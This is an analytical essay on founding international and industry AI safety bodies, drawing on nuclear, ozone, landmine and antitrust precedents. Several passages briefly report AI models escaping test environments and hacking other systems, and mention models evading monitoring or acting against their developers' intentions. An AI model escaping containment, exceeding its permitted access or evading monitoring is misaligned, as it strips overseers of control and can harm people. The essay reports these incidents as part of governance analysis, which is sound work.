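Another explanation is that governments have asked for little because they are not yet convinced that the danger is great. A government that put the benefit of the strict body at 35 instead of 30 would prefer it to the thin one by a wide margin, whoever the other founder was. The events of 2026 fit both explanations, because either would lead to vague agreements. Better evidence about the risks would help if doubt is the main obstacle. It would help less if the main obstacle is relative gains, because a government can be certain of the danger and still refuse to slow down before its rival.

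The ozone and missile treaties are exceptions to the pattern. Both demanded a lot from the countries causing the danger. The United States expected to gain from cutting ozone-destroying chemicals even if it acted alone, and under the missile treaty each superpower could see that the other was giving something up. An AI agreement would need one of these advantages, but so far it has neither. Each government fears what it would lose by slowing down alone, and neither can reliably check whether the other has slowed down.

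### Whether thin bodies grow

People who favour starting modestly can point to institutions that started small and later became strict. The IAEA opened without inspections, which are now its largest programme. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed countries to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but not to cut the chemicals that destroy it. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals altogether.

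The nuclear hotline is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up. It took them until 1971 to sign an agreement that specified events each had to report to the other, such as an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The AI channel could develop in the same way, and its first reporting rules might cover a model that escapes its developer's control. But eight years would be too long to wait for those rules if the shorter forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI are right.

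An agreement does not automatically become more effective as it grows. Almost every state joined the UN's 1992 climate convention, but global emissions kept rising. With ozone, by contrast, scientists confirmed the cause of the damage within a few years and companies developed substitutes, which made the need for stricter rules clearer and the rules cheaper to follow. The danger from AI may also become clearer, but holding back is likely to mean giving up more as models become more valuable.

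The order in which states join also matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an organisation usually ends up with deeper cooperation if it starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others later, once the rules are in place. The World AI Cooperation Organization added eight signatories in two weeks, but none of the eight has a leading lab, and more members could make strict rules harder to adopt because each brings its own demands.

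The US-China dialogue, by contrast, has the right members but no rules. People on both sides want to discuss at least some of the same things next. Bessent mentioned testing models before release, and Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A common list of tests would not require inspectors, and each country could apply it to its own labs. It would also give both governments a specific task, so delays would be easier to notice than in a general exchange of views.

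### Founding without the two leaders

Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil could found an institution without waiting for the United States and China, and leave a place for both. The middle powers should worry less about relative gains, because there are many of them and few expect to win the AI race.

In the example, the eight small states would together gain 40, enough to pay a founding cost of 25. But they would gain that much only if the leaders also took part. If the body lost half its value without the leaders, the eight would gain only 20 and would not found it. They could cover the cost only if the body kept at least 62.5% of its value. If one leader joined, the nine states could together gain up to 70, enough even for a body that cost 50.

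How useful an institution can be without the United States and China depends on its task. A scientific report loses little if the two countries don't pay for it, as long as its authors can still get information about the latest models. Middle powers could also fund joint research, or agree on the tests a model must pass before companies may sell it in their markets. But an inspectorate for the largest data centres would have little to inspect without the two countries, because few of those centres are elsewhere.

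Middle powers can put some pressure on the leaders. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Together, middle powers are also a large market. But the countries that control parts of the chip supply rely on the United States for defence, and some, including Japan and South Korea, have joined the American-led Pax Silica. Using that control against Washington would be a considerable risk for them.

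The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what a small group of founders can do and where it is weak. Canada and other middle powers led the negotiations, and 122 states signed the treaty that December. It took effect in 1999 after 40 ratifications. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but international trade in the mines still almost stopped. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use the mines.

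Members of an agreement on AI tests would risk losing access to the best models, which is less dangerous than giving up a weapon while a hostile neighbour keeps it. If one country requires tests that a lab considers too costly, the lab can stop selling there, and that country's companies fall behind their competitors. The threat to leave is weaker against twenty countries with the same requirement, because a lab that left them all would lose much of its revenue. Each of the twenty would still be tempted to exempt a lab that promised to build its next data centre there.

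## When the founders are a few labs

The labs that governments compete to attract could found a safety body themselves. They would not need a treaty, and their negotiators would already understand the technology. But the labs compete with one another, and the rules they wrote might serve their interests better than the public's.

### Why labs might move first

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. When the White House wanted a safety commitment from the industry in September 2026, it needed only six signatures. Labs also know more than most governments about how their models fail, and they could lend one another experienced testers within weeks. Many of their employees want them to act. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international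 effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

An accident at one lab can also hurt the others, because customers and politicians may blame the whole industry. Suppose each of five labs has a 2% chance per year of a serious accident. An accident would cost the lab responsible $20 billion and each of the others $10 billion, through lost customers and stricter laws. Taking part in a system of mutual safety reviews would halve a lab's risk and cost it $250 million a year.

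| Who takes part | Expected yearly cost to one lab |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.2 billion |
| All five labs | $850 million |
| The other four labs only | $800 million |

Each lab is $350 million a year better off if all five take part than if none do, and two labs would gain even if the other three didn't join. But a lab that leaves the reviews to the other four saves another $50 million. If an insurer charged labs that stayed out $100 million a year more, joining would be the better choice.

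The result depends on an accident at one lab hurting its competitors. If customers instead left that lab for its rivals, and each rival gained $2 billion, the reviews would leave each of the five labs $130 million a year worse off.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of companies founding a safety body because they feared one another's accidents. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake before recovering, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

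The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, but it threatened every company with a reactor. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny called on the industry to set and enforce its own standards. The companies had already begun to plan this, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because one badly run plant could ruin all the companies.

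INPO's main tool is peer review. About every two years, a team of its staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching operators, checking maintenance and interviewing managers. The team grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose businesses the plant endangers.

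Besides embarrassment, the companies face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. American law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at another company's plant causes more damage than that company's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

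The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can go further and close a plant. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant operator's board a scathing assessment, and the operator's two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends on the regulator behind it, because a company that ignores its peers can expect the government to step in.

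### Operators worldwide after Chernobyl

After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, nuclear operators elsewhere saw that a Soviet accident could turn voters in their own countries against nuclear power. In May 1989, while the Cold War continued, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and its members run nearly all the world's commercial nuclear plants. The companies joined directly, so their governments did not have to negotiate a treaty.

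WANO copied INPO's peer reviews, but no worldwide regulator or single insurer backs it. For years its reviews were voluntary and irregular, and they focused more on how people ran a plant than on its design. Design mattered greatly at Fukushima in 2011, where the sea wall was too low for the tsunami. Afterwards, members agreed to have every plant reviewed at least every four years and widened the reviews to include design and preparation for severe accidents.

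The American results look impressive. By the industry's figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical reactor fell from more than seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s.

INPO cannot take all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that selling plants into competitive electricity markets, often to companies that ran several, raised their output by about 10%. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO also missed some serious problems. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel,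 leaving only a thin inner lining.

The chemical industry shows what can happen without the insurer and the regulator. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied American firms from 1987 to 1996, when the programme had no effective penalties for members that broke its code, and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Firms may have joined to benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to other members.

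### What AI lacks

In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could show its weaknesses to an engineer from Georgia without losing a customer. AI labs, by contrast, compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, has helped produce a race towards ever more powerful models. Reuters, in *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), cites the same rivalry as a reason the boom in generative AI came so quickly.

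Investors add to the pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A lab that slows down may find it harder to justify such prices. But some investors could have the opposite interest. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and also has a stake in Anthropic. A shareholder in both labs gains little when one takes customers from the other, but could lose heavily if an accident discredited both.

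Labs also have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator. No American agency can yet close a lab that its peers have found unsafe, and no mutual insurer requires labs to join a safety body to get cover. Mengesha suggests a partial substitute in which labs would post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act as promised in an emergency.

Reviewers also need to agree on what good practice looks like. Nuclear engineers inspect equipment that stays in use for decades, but reviewers of AI models would have to judge new training methods before anyone had much experience with them. Mengesha adds that labs have reasons to keep their safety policies vague, since precise rules limit managers' discretion and weaken the labs' bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

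Finally, the labs have no power over outsiders. Nobody can run a nuclear plant without a licence, whereas a start-up or a Chinese lab could ignore an agreement among the leading American labs. Anthropic's safety policy allows for this by letting the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. This protects a careful lab from falling behind, but it also lets the least careful lab set the standard.

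Lifland and colleagues think this objection is weaker than it looks, because slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have less capable American models whose outputs they could train on, and worse algorithms to steal. This works only to the extent that outsiders are following the American labs, so it would not restrain a lab that could make the next advance by itself.

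### From the Frontier Model Forum to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The companies pay for the forum, which publishes guidance on safety practices and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. In the nuclear industry, similar information from the Davis-Besse plant did not reach Three Mile Island before the 1979 accident there.

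A stronger body could use the Frontier Model Forum's technical work. One Forum report describes how to test whether a model would help a novice carry out a biological attack. Some participants work through a simulation of the main steps with the model and others without it, and the testers compare their success rates. A common method like this would make labs' results easier to compare. But the Forum does not inspect or grade its members the way INPO does, and it cannot stop a release.

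In the summer of 2026, the heads of three labs, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published stricter proposals within five weeks of one another. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

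The lab leaders differed on how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but a government agency supervises it. Altman's plan had the same core elements as the other two. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

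Hassabis gave the most detail on who would do the work. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) describes his plan for an organisation led by a board of independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, with the private sector supplying most of the computers and technical staff. The organisation would update its tests every three months. At first, labs could volunteer a model for review 30 days before its general release, and the review could become compulsory once the method had been shown to work. Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and other labs, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

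The comparison with FINRA omits compulsory membership, which makes FINRA effective. American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A voluntary AI body could not threaten its members with anything similar.

By September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry-wide safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026). The body might set checkpoints that labs would have to pass as their models became more capable. Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower development, and he proposed tying each advance to requirements such as audits and tests of a model's inner workings. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the general idea.

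What the labs signed later that month was much weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September carries the signatures of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
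- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump called it morally binding.

The accord gives some support to the idea of shared exposure. It calls on companies to make sure their models do not hack other systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reported incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. All six companies accepted this language, including the three that had reported no such incidents. But each company chooses its own auditor and receives the results itself, whereas under INPO's system its competitors would read its grade. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

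### Testing each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to peer review. In the summer of 2025 they tested each other's public models once and published the results. Early in 2026 their lawyers discussed doing this regularly, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each lab would have looked for weaknesses and possible dangers in the other's models, and neither would have kept the other's data.

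OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's AI and then dropped it, and nobody has publicly explained why. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests three possible reasons. A test could reveal trade secrets. The tester could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation of it. And a written warning from a rival could become evidence in court if the lab released the model anyway and it caused harm.

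The terms make the first two explanations less convincing. The labs would have given each other access only to models already on sale, which any customer can probe. They also promised not to keep data, though each would have had to trust the other to honour this. Legal liability seems a better explanation, because a promise of secrecy would not stop a court from demanding the warning. Musk, who proposed something similar in September, said the liability of a lab that released a model after a rival's warning "would be enormous". But this is conjecture, and the labs may simply have decided the deal was not worth the effort.

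Liability could discourage useful testing even though it is meant to make companies careful. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and the finding would add $3 billion to the lab's expected legal costs from a later product failure. Agreeing to the test then costs the lab $300 million on average. The lab could avoid this cost by fixing any flaw it finds, but some flaws may be impossible to fix without withdrawing the product. Compulsory tests would remove the disadvantage of being the first to agree. A law could also protect labs that act promptly on a warning.

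The deal was also limited as a safety measure. Testing a model that is already on sale can lead to a repair, but it cannot prevent the release or catch accidents inside the lab, such as a model escaping from its test environment.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that labs could keep building smarter AI under such limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

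OpenAI acted alone when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would place the burden on its competitors too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

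OpenAI suggests measuring a model's strength by its loss, the average error it makes when predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) called on Anthropic and other labs to do the same.

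On 4 December, Anthropic published its loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. This was a small example of the assurance that founders need, because one lab gave something up and another followed within two weeks. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did not think loss alone was a good basis for a limit.

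His main reason is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures he used, with scores from Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

| OpenAI models | Comparison of loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

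A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a lab could alter its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. If the limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reward-based training, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He also proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

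These measures would cover more of what matters but be harder to compare between labs. Even loss is difficult to compare, because labs divide text into different units and test on different data. If each lab calculates its own figures, the others have to trust those figures. An outside body could run the same tests on every model, but the labs would have to give it access to models before release, which the cross-testing deal did not include.

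Most of these initiatives would not create an international institution.

| Initiative | Who would pay | Who would be bound | International? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Nobody, beyond what members agree to share | Its first six members are all American |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the labs | Volunteers at first, perhaps all frontier labs later | Led by the United States, with hopes of wider use |
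| Amodei's agency | Probably taxpayers | Labs releasing frontier models in the United States | No |
| Body discussed in September | No arrangement announced | Probably the labs that joined | The three known participants are American |
| White House Accord | Each company | Six companies, without legal force | No |
| Cross-testing deal | Probably each lab for its own tests | OpenAI and Anthropic, by contract | No |
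| OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's measures | Each lab, mainly through delay | Labs that accept them | Only if foreign labs accept them |

### Antitrust law

Competition law is an obstacle for labs that governments do not face when they negotiate. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements.

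*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that the government should help mediate and that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

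The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. If courts accepted this argument, a lab would take a legal risk just by asking in public what the law allowed.

The companies' safety worries may be sincere, and the complaint does not allege otherwise, but sincerity may not protect them in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise. From the outside, a pact to slow AI also looks like the agreement that Olson's small firms wanted, in which everyone produces less and the price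 rises.

Labs could defend a shared safety test against an antitrust claim more easily than an agreement to delay. A test need not stop anyone from improving a product, and American courts often allow technical standards whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Labs could therefore probably share accident reports and testing methods without a waiver. Agreeing not to train a model above some limit is riskier. Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt the limits individually, which might help in court, but the plaintiffs already describe a series of public statements as an offer and an acceptance.

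The kind of waiver Amodei wanted could shield deals that have little to do with safety. Regulators could issue guidance on what the government considers acceptable, but that would not stop consumers from suing, as they did in September. A law requiring all labs to observe the same limit would do more, because the labs would no longer need to agree among themselves. An international body would also have to satisfy competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere, which an American waiver would not bind.

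### Rules that suit the labs that write them

Even a legal agreement among labs might serve them better than the public. Established companies can use safety standards to keep out competitors. American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electric cables, tried to do this in 1980, when a private association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states and cities turned into law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. One plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the largest steel producer could be liable under antitrust law.

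Testing requirements would give large labs an advantage even if they followed the rules. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, a lab with yearly revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on testing one model, while a rival with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could certify each other and raise the barriers to newcomers without making AI much safer.

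The labs' leaders have some answers. The plans of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei cover only the most powerful models, so most small companies would avoid the cost. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source developers on the board, and Amodei would leave the final decision to a government agency. Mengesha proposes a technical panel whose members change regularly, so that companies have less time to win them over.

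These measures help, but testers could still depend on the labs for computers, staff and their next jobs. Founders can also ignore a sensible safeguard, as the oil industry did after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. A presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and warned against running it through the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. The industry set up its new safety centre there anyway.

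Government control would not remove the danger, since companies can influence an agency too, but the public could at least demand an explanation if the agency approved a dangerous model. An American agency, however, would be hardly more accountable to other countries than an American industry body. Foreign labs would have little say over its tests, and their governments might suspect the agency of designing them to protect American companies. WANO's founders addressed this problem by including Soviet operators from the start and putting one of the organisation's regional centres in Moscow.

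## Ways to lower the cost of founding

WANO's founders needed no treaty because the operators joined directly. A body that binds governments usually needs one, so its founders have to deal with free riding, hard bargaining and mistrust before it can open. Diplomats have several ways of doing this, but most postpone part of the difficulty rather than remove it.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

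A state that pays early loses its money if too few others follow. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk because the treaty doesn't take effect, and no state owes anything, until a stated number of states have ratified it.

In the earlier example, twelve states would each gain 10 from a body that costs 60 to found. A state that paid its share of 6 would lose that money if fewer than nine others paid. If the treaty binds nobody until ten states have ratified it, that risk disappears, and governments no longer have to guess how reliable their partners are. But two states can still stay out and benefit without paying.

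The clause could instead require all twelve states to join. Each would then pay 5 for a net gain of 5, and none could free ride, because under the clause any refusal would stop the project. But the threat to abandon the project is hard to believe. If one state refused, the other eleven could pay about 5.5 each for a net gain of about 4.5, so they would be tempted to drop the clause and go ahead. The same is true if a state refuses when the group is down to ten, nine or eight. Only at seven would one refusal stop the project, since the remaining six would each have to pay 10 for a benefit of 10.

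Scott Barrett built a theory on this kind of reasoning in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He concluded that when the gains from cooperation are large, agreements that no member wants to leave tend to have few members.

A threshold can also give a great deal of power to the last state needed to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Before ratifying in 2004, Russia obtained generous credit for its forests and European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The test ban treaty is more rigid because it names the 44 countries that must ratify it, so no other country can replace one that doesn't.

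An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of computing power have joined, instead of once a set number of countries have. If the United States has 75% of the power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold by itself, and the treaty could take effect without China. Any threshold above 85% would require both to join. Neither would then have to restrain its labs while the other raced ahead, but either could block the treaty by staying out.

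### The Montreal Protocol

Barrett's main example of a treaty that overcame free riding is the Montreal Protocol. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it and agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it started on schedule in January 1989. The United States and the European Community used so much that the treaty could hardly have started without both.

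The protocol also limited trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained CFCs. A country that met the limits without joining was exempt.

Suppose there are ten countries, and joining costs each of them 3. For every pair of countries where one has joined and the other hasn't, each loses trade worth 1. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which a country gets whether it joins or not.

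| Other countries that have joined | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9 | −3 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 7 | −5 | −7 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 |

The first few countries to join would lose heavily. Once seven others have joined, a country does better by joining than by staying out, and the advantage grows with each new member. A clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until eight countries have ratified it spares the early members their losses. After that, trade gives the remaining countries a reason to join.

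In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that these trade limits held the agreement together. The threat was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the limits, CFC production could have moved to non-members, whose goods would have undercut those of members' companies. The threat worked well enough that members rarely had to act on it.

Poor countries had done little of the damage to the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low CFC consumption an extra ten years to comply. China and India still didn't join, and their consumption was likely to grow. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified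 the protocol.

In the example, a fund that covered the whole cost of 3 would lower the tipping point from seven other members to five. The real protocol also benefited because the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone.

### Chips in place of CFCs

Restrictions on trade in advanced chips are the most likely substitute for the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import these chips only if an international agency had certified the country's rules for frontier AI. Governments would first give each chip a unique number and keep a register. They would then track chips from owner to owner, carry out random audits, and eventually build controls into the hardware.

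A country without chips can rent them abroad, so cloud companies would have to apply the same rule. Members could also bar uncertified AI products from their markets, which would put pressure on labs that already have enough chips.

China is among the objectors, and many people there see chip controls as a way of holding the country back. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), drafted mostly by Chinese institutions, criticises "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking and calls for a framework centred on the UN. It also argues that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chip makers would lose sales, and in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American controls a failure.

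A certified country would get its chips regardless of its alliances, which is not the case under current American controls. But the US government would have to stop deciding alone who may buy chips, and it shows little sign of wanting to. When the American treasury secretary proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026, chip controls were not part of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

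The threat of chip limits would also work poorly on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The allies that supply the United States with chips and chip-making machines are unlikely to cut it off. China already faces restrictions, so founders would have to offer to ease them. Chip limits could persuade the many countries that want to build data centres to join, and so keep a reckless lab from moving to one of them.

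### Starting small

Founders can also begin with a few willing states, so that they don't have to find terms everyone accepts. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, this way in 1989, with 16 members and no treaty. In 2000 it began to publish a list of uncooperative jurisdictions, and banks became wary of dealing with them. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

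Pressure on outsiders seems to matter a great deal. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled groups of countries that agree to cut emissions. Without penalties for outsiders, the only stable groups cut very little, but with a small tariff on outsiders' goods, a large group making deep cuts was stable.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions and companies to start an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build expertise, and provide a place to share information about serious risks. It would not license every model. They want it to build on the network of AI institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced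 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but the agency could start without waiting for them. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) also describes smaller and regional gatherings as more promising than huge summits.

A body can also start with few powers and gain more. Belfield lays out five phases for an AI agency:

1. National institutes test frontier models.
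2. They develop their network.
3. The AI summits work out safeguards.
4. The agency monitors whether countries comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The first two phases are partly complete. The third has stalled because the summits turned to other subjects after 2024. A phased plan lets founders put off disputes over inspections, but it can continue only if governments still want the next phase when the time comes.

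The easiest option is to give an existing organisation a new task. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks that AI causes, and that the UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Neither would need a new treaty. But the organisation would keep its existing members and voting rules. The UN works by consensus, so negotiators there may end up with whatever the least willing member accepts. Funding may also be lacking. Chesterman writes that when UN members discussed AI at their 2024 Summit of the Future, they had neither the appetite nor the funding for an ambitious new body.

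All three approaches risk leaving states with a thin body in place of a strict one. In the earlier example, ten states together gained 9 from a thin body and 44 from a strict one. Suppose that holding out for the strict body has a 30% chance of success and otherwise leaves the states with nothing. Holding out is then worth 13.2 on average, so starting with the thin body is better if it has more than a 12% chance of growing into the strict one. If holding out had a 50% chance of success, the thin body would need a 37% chance of growing. Starting small therefore makes most sense when the strict body is out of reach anyway, which fairly describes an AI inspectorate in 2026. It makes less sense for testing standards, where a group of willing states could adopt strict rules from the start.

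### Seed money from philanthropists

Private donors could pay to set up a body before governments agree to fund it. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that one or more philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars to fund a team of 50 to 60 experts for three years. The team would help governments draft compatible laws, develop a trial version of a global licensing standard for AI systems, and bring together the groups that write technical standards. The UN could then take over the institution. Harris and Deb call it "interim" because they think it could not succeed for long without a democratic mandate.

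Private donors have given large sums to international institutions. The media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The UN kept control of how it used the money. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the US government's $893 million.

A closer precedent is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, made a conditional pledge of the kind described above, offering $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments contributed another $100 million. Governments had met the condition by 2009. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, but the agency still had to find a host country and negotiate terms, and the fuel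 did not arrive in Kazakhstan until 2019.

Donors can pay for offices, staff, draft treaties, trial versions of safety tests, and the attendance of delegates from poor countries at the negotiations. They cannot buy ratification, a lab's permission to examine an unreleased model, or a government's consent to inspections. Donations are therefore most useful for scientific assessment and standards, where the work itself can persuade governments, and least useful for verification.

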